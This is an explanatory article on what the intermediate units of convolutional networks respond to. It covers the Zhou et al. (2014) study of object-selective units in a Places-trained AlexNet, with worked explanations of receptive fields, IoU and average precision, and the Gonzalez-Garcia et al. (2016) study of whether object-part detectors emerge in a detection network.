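# What intermediate units in scene-classification networks reveal about objects and parts

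## Scene labels, object detection and units: the background

Scene classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one category of place, such as beach, kitchen or bakery. The survey *Deep Learning for Scene Classification* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines a scene as a coherent view of a real environment, with a background and several objects arranged in it. Since 2012 the usual tool has been the convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives one score per category. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the scoring rules by adjusting millions of weights on labelled photographs until the right category tends to score highest.

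A scene network is trained to name places. Its training data pair a picture of a bedroom with the word "bedroom" but don't label the bed. Yet in 2014, researchers who examined the intermediate layers of such networks reported components that respond to beds and lamps. Experiments on what these networks represent internally rely on a few technical ideas, starting with what information a label includes and leaves out.

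### One bedroom, three kinds of label

A photograph of a hotel bedroom with a double bed, a desk, curtains and four lamps can be labelled in three ways. A scene label describes the whole picture in one word, "bedroom". An object label for the whole image names one kind of object in it, such as "lamp", but doesn't show where the lamp is, how many there are, or whether the room has a bed. For the third kind of label, which gives locations, an annotator draws a tight box round every lamp and every bed and writes the class name on each, or, more finely, marks the exact pixels that belong to each object (a pixel mask).

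Researchers prefer coarse labels in large part because they cost less. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares giving 150,000 images one object label each with marking 60,000 images for the presence or absence of 200 kinds of object. If annotators answer a separate question about each kind of object in each image, the second job takes 80 times the effort, not counting the work of drawing boxes around the objects.

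The standard source of object labels is ImageNet, which in 2014 held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Training "on ImageNet" usually means training on the subset used for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each image in the subset has one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, with no indication of which one the label names. The organisers therefore used the top-5 error, which allows five answers per image and counts an error only if all five are wrong.

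Places is the counterpart for scenes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, describe its final form, which has 10,624,928 photographs in 434 categories. Each category is a space that a human body would fit into, including closets and showers. They searched the web for scene names combined with adjectives ("messy bedroom"), then paid crowdworkers to go through the results one category at a time and answer yes or no to whether each picture fit. The workers never labeled the objects in a picture. Researchers usually train networks on one of two subsets, Places205, with about 2.4 million training images, or Places365-Standard, with 1.8 million. The number in each name is the number of categories.

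Scene and object datasets overlap somewhat. The full ImageNet shares 88 scene categories with Places. The 1,000 ImageNet categories also once included "New Zealand beach", which the organisers dropped in 2011 because nobody could draw a sensible bounding box around it.

Object detection is harder than naming what is in a picture. A program that only has to output "bed" may rely on the curtains and bedside tables, and its score would be the same as if it had recognised the bed itself. In 2011 the competition organisers added a task in which entrants also had to draw a box round one instance of the named object, to test whether algorithms had learned how the object itself looks rather than the context it appears in. Full object detection joined the competition in 2013 with 200 object classes. It requires a box round every instance of every target class, and programs lose marks for missing an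 object, drawing a second box on the same object, or drawing a box where there is no such object.

### From photograph to activation map

Many of the early experiments examine AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25 per cent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification track.

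A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, measuring 11 × 11 × 3 in AlexNet's first layer. The network places the block over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). It then moves the block four pixels along, a distance called the stride, and repeats the calculation, row by row, until it has covered the image. The result is a grid of 55 × 55 numbers, the filter's activation map for that photograph. Its values are high where the image matches the pattern in the weights. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, the filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the image.

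AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters and so produces 96 maps. The second layer applies its filters to those maps, as the first layer did to the image's colour channels, and each later convolutional layer does the same with the maps passed to it. A pooling step follows the first, second and fifth layers. It keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and moves the window two cells at a time, which shrinks the maps. The final layers are fully connected, so each value depends on the whole of the last set of maps, and the values are no longer arranged in a grid.

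A unit is one such filter together with the map it produces. Some authors call this a "channel", "feature map" or "neuron", though "neuron" can also mean a single cell of a single map. Krizhevsky and colleagues must be counting cells when they say AlexNet has 500,000 neurons, because its five convolutional layers have only 1,376 units in total.

The other recurring network is VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers all use 3 × 3 filters, and they increase from 64 units in the first to 512 in the last. Researchers can train either network on ImageNet or Places with hardly any change beyond the number of output categories, so they can hold the architecture fixed and vary only the labels.

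### How much of the image can reach a unit

One cell of an activation map depends on a limited square of the photograph, its receptive field. In the first layer of AlexNet the square is simply the size of the filter, 11 pixels a side. Deeper in, a cell depends on several cells of the previous layer, each with a square of its own, and the squares only partly overlap. The region therefore grows with every layer whose window is wider than one cell. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the side length after *L* layers as

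$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$$

where *k* is the width of a layer's filter or pooling window and *s* its stride. Each layer adds its width less one, multiplied by all the strides before it.

The chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* lists the sizes needed to work this through. The first convolution gives 1 + 10 = 11 pixels. Its stride of 4 means that the first pooling window adds 2 × 4, which makes 19. Neighbouring cells are now 8 pixels apart, so the 5 × 5 filters of the second layer add 4 × 8 and the pooling after them 2 × 8, for a total of 67. From there on cells lie 16 pixels apart, and each of the remaining three convolutions, as well as the last pooling step, adds 32. The results agree with the sizes that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) list in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the paper that started this line of work:

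| AlexNet layer | Units | Cells in each map | Theoretical receptive field, pixels a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling (pool1) | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| Second pooling (pool2) | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| Third convolution (conv3) | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| Fourth convolution (conv4) | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| Last pooling (pool5) | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 |

VGG-16 has a receptive field of similar size, 212 pixels across after its last pooling step, but it builds up through many small increases. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7.

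These numbers limit what a unit can respond to. If the bed fills half of a 224-pixel photograph, a unit in the first pooling layer takes in only a stretch of its edge or a patch of blanket, so training cannot make that unit respond to the whole bed. A unit in the last pooling layer could, but it may not, because the pixels inside a receptive field do not all have equal influence. A pixel near the centre can affect the result along many paths through the network, while one at the edge can do so along very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in idealised stacks of layers, influence falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In those stacks, the width of the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field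 grows in proportion to the number of layers.

Papers use the term "effective receptive field" differently. Luo and colleagues use it for the smaller region with real influence, while Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use it for everything that could have an influence, which is the theoretical field.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detection program looks for lamps in the hotel bedroom and outputs a box and a confidence for each one it proposes. Whether a slightly misplaced box counts as correct is usually decided by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the proposed box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the left bedside lamp is 40 pixels wide and 60 tall, and the proposed box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes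 share 30 × 60 = 1,800 pixels and together cover 50 × 60 = 3,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the shift is 20 pixels, the proposed box covers only half the lamp and the IoU drops to 1,200 / 3,600, or 0.33, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

Here are five proposals for the four lamps, in order of confidence, with the running scores:

| Confidence | Lamp | IoU | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
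|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Left bedside | 0.60 | Correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Right bedside | 0.33 | Wrong, too far off | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.80 | Desk | 0.75 | Correct | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Desk again | 0.65 | Wrong, duplicate | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | Floor | 0.55 | Correct | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision is the share of proposed boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real lamps that the program has found. Accepting only very confident boxes gives high precision and low recall, while a laxer threshold usually lowers precision and raises recall. Average precision summarizes results across all thresholds in one number. Its simplest form averages, over all the lamps, the precision at the row where each lamp is first found, with zero for any lamp that is never found. Here that gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0) / 4,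 or about 0.57. On a full test set, the calculation covers all images together, one object class at a time.

The same error in a box's edges lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an object 10 pixels square inside a proposed box 20 pixels square. The box is only about five pixels out on each side, which is no worse than a typical human annotator's error, but the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. They therefore lowered the IoU threshold for small objects. IoU can also be computed on pixel masks by counting pixels instead of measuring box areas, and researchers later used this form to compare units with the labelled pixels of the Broden data set.

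### Two meanings of "object detector"

In the competition, an object detector is a complete system, trained on labelled boxes, that takes a photograph and returns class names, boxes and confidences. Zhou and colleagues used "object detectors" in the title of their 2014 paper to mean units, which are single filters inside a scene network whose activation maps are high where, for example, a lamp appears.

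A unit in a scene-classification network differs greatly from an object detector. The unit outputs a grid of numbers without a name, and a person names it "lamp" after looking at the images that activate it most. Someone must also choose a threshold to turn the grid into regions, and two lamps side by side may then merge into one region. Training did not penalize the unit for missing a lamp, so it may respond to bedside lamps and stay at zero for chandeliers. A unit can therefore have high precision on the images that activate it most strongly but poor recall over all lamps. Calling a unit "object-selective" is a weaker claim than calling it a detector, because it means only that the unit responds more to one kind of object than to other things. Much of the later dispute is over how much more than this the evidence supports.

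It was not obvious in advance that a scene network would contain units that respond to objects. Zhou and colleagues note that a place could also be recognised by its textures, by the overall layout of the image, or by fragments that match no particular object. A network could in principle tell bedrooms from kitchens in any of these ways, and its accuracy would not reveal which it used. Zhou and colleagues also give a reason for studying scene networks first. The fragments of a face that are most useful for recognising it need not be the eyes, nose and mouth, so a unit that responds to some face fragment is hard to interpret. The parts of a bedroom, such as the bed, the side table and the lamp, have everyday names, and an observer can check a unit against them. Relying on names, however, makes it much easier to overlook a unit that responds to something without one.

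## A scene network and an object network compared, 2014

In their 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, AlexNet. Both were trained from scratch, one to sort photographs into the 205 scene categories of Places205 and the other to sort them into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. Most of the comparison concerns the last pooling layer, pool5, which has 256 units in each network.

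The scene network's first answer is right for 50.0 per cent of test photographs. People reach only about 80 per cent on such labels, according to MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (2015), because they disagree about what to call a place. To try the object network on scenes, Zhou and colleagues kept its learned features, fitted a linear classifier on top of them, and got 40.8 per cent on the same test. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) had suggested in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* that features learned from ImageNet were not good enough for scene recognition, and the nine-point gap supports this. Still, 40.8 per cent is high for features learned by naming objects, since guessing among the 205 categories would give 0.5 per cent.

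To find where the two networks differ, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 photographs through both. Roughly half were object pictures from ImageNet and half were scenes from SUN, an older database. For each layer they listed the 100 photographs with the highest average activation. The lists were similar in the second pooling layer, where 55 of the 100 came from ImageNet for the object network and 47 for the scene network. They differed clearly from the fourth convolution onwards, and in the second fully connected layer the counts were 78 and 24. The early layers of the two networks are therefore much alike, and the effect of training shows mainly in the later ones.

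The two training sets differed in their pictures as well as their labels. An ImageNet picture usually shows one main thing, while a Places picture shows a whole room or street with many things in it. The scene network also trained on twice as many pictures. If its units respond to different things from the object network's, these differences could be part of the reason, along with the labels.

### Why a scene network might need objects

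Besides the everyday names of a bedroom's parts, Zhou and colleagues had another reason to look for objects in the scene network: things differ in how rigidly their parts are arranged. The parts of a face always sit in nearly the same arrangement, so an algorithm can recognise faces about equally well using many different ways of dividing them into pieces.

The objects in a bedroom are arranged much more loosely. The lamp may stand to the left or right of the bed, or on a desk across the room. A unit that responded only to a lamp beside the corner of a pillow would miss most lamps, whereas a unit that responded to the lamp alone would detect it wherever it stood, and would also help identify living rooms and hotel lobbies. Zhou and colleagues call objects a distributed code for scenes, meaning that the same objects recur across many scene categories and each category has its own combination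 of them.

This argument makes it plausible that a scene network would develop object units, but doesn't show that it must. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Quoc Le had already found object units in a network trained without labels, but they report units for many more kinds of object.

### Stripping photographs down

The first experiment tests what the scene network as a whole, rather than its individual units, needs from a photograph. Zhou and colleagues took a photograph that the network classified correctly and divided it into segments along its edges. They deleted the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct category, then repeated this with what remained until the classification failed. The result is a "minimal image", which holds roughly the least information the network needs to classify the scene. They deleted each segment by editing the differences between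 neighbouring pixels instead of the pixels themselves, a computer graphics technique that blends the gap into its surroundings.

Minimal bedrooms usually still contained the region of the bed, and minimal art galleries the paintings on the walls. This led Zhou and colleagues to repeat the procedure with SUN photographs in which people had outlined every object by hand, so that each deletion removed one labelled object and they could count which ones survived:

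| Scene | Objects left in the minimal image, with the share of images that kept them |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The bookstore figures come from Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), which repeats the comparison. An early version of the paper gives 96 per cent for all three bookstore objects.

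The second round shows which objects matter to the network. The bed survived in 87 per cent of bedroom photographs. A wall often takes up as much of the photograph as the bed but survived far less often, so size alone doesn't explain the bed's survival rate. In the other 13 per cent of bedrooms, the network still gave the right answer without the bed. This round can't show that the network uses objects rather than textures or fragments, because every segment was an object.

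The percentages also depend on the order of deletion. If either of two objects is enough for the network to recognise the scene, the procedure deletes one early, and the other then becomes indispensable. An object may therefore have a low percentage even though the network uses it, because something else in the picture could take its place.

### How much of a photograph drives a unit

Zhou and colleagues next set out to find which part of a photograph a given unit responds to. The theoretical receptive field of a pool5 unit covers most of the image, so it gives little indication of whether the unit responds to a lamp, a bed or the whole room. They therefore measured the field empirically.

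For each unit, the researchers picked the photographs out of the 200,000 that activated it most strongly. They covered an 11-by-11-pixel square of each photograph with a random patch, ran the altered photograph through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this across the whole photograph, moving the patch three pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image this gives 72 positions in each direction, or 5,184 altered copies, which agrees with their figure of about 5,000. A large change means that the covered spot strongly affects the unit's activation. Plotting the changes by position gives what they call a discrepancy map. For a unit that responds to lamps, for example, the map would be high over a lamp and low over the carpet.

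The lamp is in a different place in each photograph. Before averaging the maps, Zhou and colleagues shifted each one so that its centre lay on the place where the unit had been most active. The averaged map shows the shape and size of the region that affects the unit. The sizes below, in pixels a side, are averages over the units of a layer, with the spread between units:

| Layer | Theoretical field | Scene network, measured | Object network, measured |
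|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the first pooling layer, the measured receptive field is almost as large as the theoretical one. By pool5 it is little more than a third as wide as the theoretical field and covers about a tenth of the photograph. Luo and colleagues later derived a similar shrinkage for idealised stacks of layers. A field this size is large enough for a lamp or a painting, but not for a bed that fills half the picture. A unit that responds to such a bed is probably responding to a piece of it, such as the headboard or the pillows, or to several pieces at neighbouring positions in the map.

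The measured receptive fields of the two networks are almost the same size in every layer, so if the scene network has more units for whole objects, larger receptive fields don't explain the difference.

The method probably underestimates the size of the receptive fields somewhat. An 11-pixel patch hides only a small part of a large object, and if the rest of the object keeps the unit active, the activation hardly changes and the covered spot seems unimportant. Covering two spots at once could give a different result, but Zhou and colleagues covered only one at a time.

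### Asking people what a unit responds to

With the fields measured, Zhou and colleagues could cut out of each photograph just the region where a unit was active above some threshold. They showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A worker saw the 60 top regions for one unit and did three things:

1. The worker typed a word or phrase for what the regions have in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". There was no list to choose from.
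2. The worker marked the images that didn't fit that description.
3. The worker assigned the description to one of six levels of abstraction: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

To catch careless work, three extra images with strongly negative scores for the unit were included. Workers couldn't submit the task unless they marked these images as misfits.

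Zhou and colleagues preferred people to an existing set of labelled images because no set at the time covered everything from edges and colours to objects and scenes. People can also spot a common element that no dataset has a label for, like the top two-thirds of a face. The drawback is that a worker must put the common element into words and fit it into one of the six levels. An early version of the paper used different levels. It separated simple elements from colours and had a level for shapes, but it had none for object parts or surfaces, so a unit for dogs' legs would have had to go under "shape" or "object".

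A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the description. A pool5 unit of the scene network that a worker labelled "lamps" had a precision of 84 per cent. The figure was 96 per cent for "legs", 93 for "ocean", 70 for "pool table" and 54 for "shrubs". Zhou and colleagues counted only units with a precision above 75 per cent, or more than 45 of the 60 images, when they compared levels across layers. This cut-off excludes units like "shrubs", whose labels describe only part of what they respond to. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer passed.

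The criterion covers only a unit's strongest responses, to 60 photographs out of 200,000, or 0.03 per cent of the set. A unit could pass if those 60 responses were all to lamps, yet still respond moderately to thousands of bright windows. Later critics of the label "detector" raised this weakness.

### What the units respond to, by layer

In both networks, units in the first two pooling layers mostly respond to simple elements and colours, and the share of units that respond to objects and scenes grows towards pool5. Antonio Torralba, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that more than half the units in the first layer respond to lines or simple colours.

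The two networks differ in how abstract their later units become. In conv4 and pool5, the scene network has a larger share of object and scene units. The object network has more units for object parts, with a peak around conv4, and more for simple elements and colours. Surprisingly, the network trained to name objects has fewer units for whole objects than the network trained without object labels. This may be because intermediate units tend to respond to the components of whatever the final layer has to name. An object unit in the scene network, such as one for the beds or lamps in a bedroom, would then be the counterpart of a part unit in the object network, such as one for a dog's head or legs.

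Zhou and colleagues also listed the objects that pool5 units respond to. In the scene network, the largest group, 15 units, responds to buildings. Six units respond to lamps, each to a particular type, and nine to people of different sizes or doing different things. Others respond to trees, mountains, bookcases, swimming pools, lighthouses, phone booths and icebergs. In the object network, 15 units respond to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. Next come birds, people, wheels and various animal heads and faces. This reflects ImageNet, which has many animal categories. The scene network's chart has 52 different names and the object network's has 28, some of them near duplicates such as "leg" and "legs".

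Having several units for one object could help the scene network. A desk lamp suggests a different room from a ceiling lamp, and a single unit for all lamps would not distinguish them. To find all the lamps in a photograph, one would have to combine at least the six lamp units.

### Why some objects and not others

The scene network's training labels did not identify objects such as lamps and lighthouses, so something else must determine which objects get units. Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations. The objects with units might be those that appear most often in photographs of places, or those that help most in distinguishing one kind of place from another.

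Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations on 8,220 SUN photographs from the same 205 categories, with all their objects labeled. None of these photographs is in Places. The researchers first matched the workers' descriptions by hand to SUN's object names and counted the pool5 units for each object. To test the first explanation, they compared these counts with how often each object occurs in the photographs. The correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

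To test the second explanation, Zhou and colleagues needed a measure of how informative each object is. They measured how well one could classify scenes from each object's labels alone, then counted the scene categories for which each object was the most useful. These counts correlated with the unit counts at 0.84.

The lists of objects give some idea of where the two explanations, an object's frequency and its usefulness for telling scenes apart, make different predictions. Walls are the most frequent object in SUN, but they have fewer units than buildings, trees or floors. They appear in nearly every indoor photograph, so they don't help much in telling an office from a bedroom. Cushions are the twelfth most frequent object, but the scene network has no units for them. It does have units for lighthouses, windmills and icebergs, which are not among the 50 most frequent objects but are each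 almost enough to identify a particular kind of place.

The difference between 0.54 and 0.84 is large, and it fits the training, since the scene labels are the only signal that shapes what units respond to. But these are only two correlations from one network. The two explanations, an object's frequency and its value as a clue to the scene, also overlap, because an object has to occur fairly often to be the best clue to many categories. Zhou and colleagues don't report how strong the second correlation is once frequency is held constant. They conclude that only objects informative for the training task will emerge, and they leave finding tasks that would bring out other objects to future work. If they are right, coarse labels do yield information about objects, but which objects depends on the 205 categories chosen for the dataset, and a different list of places might have produced a unit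 for cushions.

### Scoring the units on labelled photographs

If a unit responds to beds, its activation map should also show where the bed is. Zhou and colleagues point out that the scene network could then classify the scene and locate the objects in a single pass, using the last layer for the scene and the units that workers had labelled for the objects. They demonstrate this by drawing boxes around the regions where units are strongly active and adding the workers' labels.

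They then compared the regions with the labelled objects in SUN. They report IoU, which they call the Jaccard index, and average precision, and they give both figures for eight examples:

| Object | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
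| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call the performance of many units very high and take it as strong evidence that the units detect these objects. Judged by average precision, this is fair for the bed unit, since a bed is usually present when the unit is strongly active. But the wardrobe unit's average precision of 12.7 per cent is poor, even though its top images were clear enough to name it after wardrobes.

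The IoU values are all low, and even the bed scores less than half the usual threshold of 0.5. This is partly because the grid is coarse. A pool5 map has 6 × 6 cells spaced 32 pixels apart, so it can't trace the outline of anything small, and a washing machine in the corner of a room may cover only one or two cells. The narrow fields probably also contribute, since a unit that responds to the pillows marks only part of the bed. The low scores are not surprising, because no one had trained the units to outline anything. A unit can therefore be a fairly good sign that an object is present but a poor guide to its extent.

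Zhou's thesis leaves out these scores but repeats most of the other results. The next chapter describes Network Dissection, which automatically scores every unit against labelled pixels without first asking workers for a name.

### The units without an object

Zhou and colleagues write that 115 of the 256 units in the scene network's pool5 layer don't detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. Their conference slides, as reproduced in Hays's university lecture *Convolutional Neural Networks*, list 151 object units in the scene network and 59 in the object network. Neither the paper nor the slides explain the difference between 141 and 151. It has little effect on the comparison, because the scene network has more than twice as many object units on either count.

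A bigger uncertainty is what Zhou and colleagues counted as an object. Their list of objects includes grass, sky, sand and water, which are closer to the level described to workers as regions and surfaces. The totals of 141 and 151 also can't come from the 75 per cent precision criterion. The chart of levels covers only units above that precision, and its axis for objects ends at 20 per cent of a layer, or about 51 units in pool5. The totals must therefore include less precise units, units from other levels, or both. This means the claim that more than half of the units in pool5 detect objects uses a looser standard than the comparison by layer.

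Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 115 units that don't detect objects may be the result of incomplete training, or may respond to textures or parts that complement the objects. They say they can't rule out other representations working alongside the object units. Torralba told MIT News that the other half of the units at the top of the network detect objects badly, "or we just don't know what they are doing". He thought some may respond to pieces that have no name.

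Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who commented on the work for MIT News, was most excited that a network trained on labels like "kitchen" might pick up visual elements that people have no words for and so could not have labeled themselves.

The 2014 results come from one trained network of each kind. In 2015 it was unclear whether another scene network would develop the same units. Torralba's group was retraining theirs from scratch on the same data to see whether it would learn to detect the same objects or different ones that worked equally well.

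Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the scene network relies on its object units. In every experiment they altered photographs or recorded activations, but they never altered a unit. Unit 116 in pool5 responds to beds, and a minimal bedroom image usually contains the bed, but this doesn't show that the network uses unit 116 to recognise bedrooms. The bed could raise the score for "bedroom" mainly through other units, including some of the 115 without an object name. Testing this requires setting unit 116 to zero and checking whether the network still recognises bedrooms. Researchers only did this kind of ablation on scene networks in later work.

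## Object parts in a network trained for detection

In the 2014 comparison, the object network had more part units than the scene network, but this finding relied on crowdworkers' descriptions of each unit's 60 strongest responses. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested units against photographs in which annotators had outlined legs, wheels and ears. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained for object detection, but they repeated the test on networks trained to classify objects and scenes, so the results are also evidence about how much the training labels matter.

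### An AlexNet trained on boxes

The network comes from R-CNN, a detection system that Girshick and colleagues published in 2014. A separate program first proposes regions of the photograph that may hold an object. R-CNN cuts out each region with a little of its surroundings, warps it to a fixed size and passes it to AlexNet, which assigns it to one of 20 object classes or to "background". The network was first trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on boxes from PASCAL VOC 2012, a much smaller dataset. The box labels name whole objects, such as cows and bicycles, but not their parts, just as the labels used to train a scene network don't name objects such as beds.

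Agrawal, Girshick and Malik had earlier looked for whole-object units in a network of this kind, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014). They pointed out that a unit whose ten strongest responses are all to cats may still ignore most other cats, so they computed each fifth-layer unit's average precision over all the labelled boxes. Single units did well for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. The researchers then trained classifiers on subsets of the 256 units, adding the most useful units first. For people, one unit gave half the performance of the full set, and ten gave 90 per cent. Birds and boats took 80 units to reach 90 per cent, and most classes took 30 to 40.

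If a network uses dozens of units to recognise a bird, some of them might respond to the bird's parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked for such units with PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with pixel masks for object parts. They merged similar parts, such as front and back wheels, and dropped parts that were tiny or very rare, which left 105 parts in 16 object classes. They then drew a box round each remaining mask.

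### From a peak to a box

A unit outputs a grid of numbers, but a part detector has to output boxes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore treated each local maximum of the activation map, a cell with a higher value than its neighbours, as one proposed detection. They used the activation at the peak as the confidence and set no minimum. Their first guess at the box was the peak's receptive field.

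The theoretical field is usually far too big a guess at a part's extent. For a fifth-layer unit before the last pooling step, it is 163 pixels a side, in a crop only 227 pixels across. Even if a part lies entirely inside the field, the IoU can reach 0.4 only if the part fills 40 per cent of it. A square part would have to be about 103 pixels a side, so a cow's ear is too small to count. The field is also always square, even when the part is long and thin like a leg, and the part may lie towards one edge of it.

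The researchers therefore fitted a regressor, a formula that predicts the part's box from the peak. They fitted one for every pairing of a unit with a part. Its inputs are eleven numbers: the two coordinates of the centre of the field, and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 block of cells around the peak. Its outputs set the centre, width and height of the new box. The training examples were peaks whose field had its centre inside a labelled part. For each output, the fit chose the weights that minimise

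$$\sum_{k} a_k \,(t_k - w \cdot \gamma_k)^2$$

where *γ* stands for the eleven inputs, *t* for the correct value, *w* for the weights and *a* for the activation at the peak, so that strong responses count for more. The reasoning is that a unit deserves credit if it responds at a consistent position relative to the part, even when its field doesn't fit the part tightly.

After removing duplicate boxes, they counted a box as correct if its IoU with a labelled part was at least 0.4, and computed average precision as for any detector. They made the test easy in other ways too, by giving the network only crops of the right object, so that a unit tested on cow heads was tested only on images of cows, and by using photographs on which the network had been trained.

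Averaged over the 105 parts, the best single fifth-layer unit for each part has an average precision of 19.0 per cent with the regressor and 6.1 per cent without it.

### Choosing units that work together

One unit may respond to wheels seen from the side but miss those seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested combinations of units. A combination's detections are all the detections of its units. Adding a unit can raise recall, but it also adds that unit's false detections. With 256 units there are 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, too many to try, and picking the units with the best individual scores doesn't work well because they tend to detect the same wheels.

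A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, searched for combinations of units that detect parts. It began with 200 random combinations of about five units each and scored each by its average precision. Combinations with higher scores were more likely to pass on their units to the next round. The algorithm then mixed pairs of combinations and switched some units in or out at random. After 100 rounds, the best combinations had an average precision of 24.2 per cent across all parts. Taking the same number of individually best units gave only 18.8 per cent, slightly worse than the single best unit, and using all 256 units gave 9.2 per cent. Ten runs for car wheels, each from a different random start, ended with almost identical scores.

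### Which parts emerged

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say that a part has emerged if the best fifth-layer combination exceeds 30 per cent average precision, which they call a generous threshold. By this criterion 34 of the 105 parts emerged. The results for some of the parts, in per cent, are as follows:

| Part | Best first-layer unit | Best fifth-layer unit | Best fifth-layer combination | Units in it |
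|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 | 42 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Aeroplane body | 17.7 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Aeroplane engine | 2.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 25 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
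| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

A first-layer unit responds to an edge or a colour in an 11-pixel square, yet one scores 73 per cent as a detector of bottle bodies. Without the regressor, such units score zero on large parts like torsos. The bottle score is probably high because the body is always in about the same place in a tight crop of a bottle, so a regressor given the coordinates of the unit's peak can place a good box with hardly any information from the unit. The crop therefore explains much of the high scores for bottle bodies and torsos. Heads and wheels are better evidence that units detect parts. With the same crops, the single-unit score for a person's head rises from 6.6 per cent in the first layer to 58.2 in the fifth.

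A more lenient criterion counts a part as covered if a combination of units finds more than half of its labelled examples, regardless of false alarms. By this criterion, the network covers 71 of the 105 parts. For about half of those 71, the units also respond to so much else that their average precision is 30 per cent or below. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call these units weak part detectors.

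The parts that emerged tend to be either large, like torsos, or useful for recognising the object, like the wheels of a bicycle. Average precision has a correlation of 0.7 with a part's size relative to its object, but bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads reach an average precision of around 60 per cent while taking up only about a fifth of the object.

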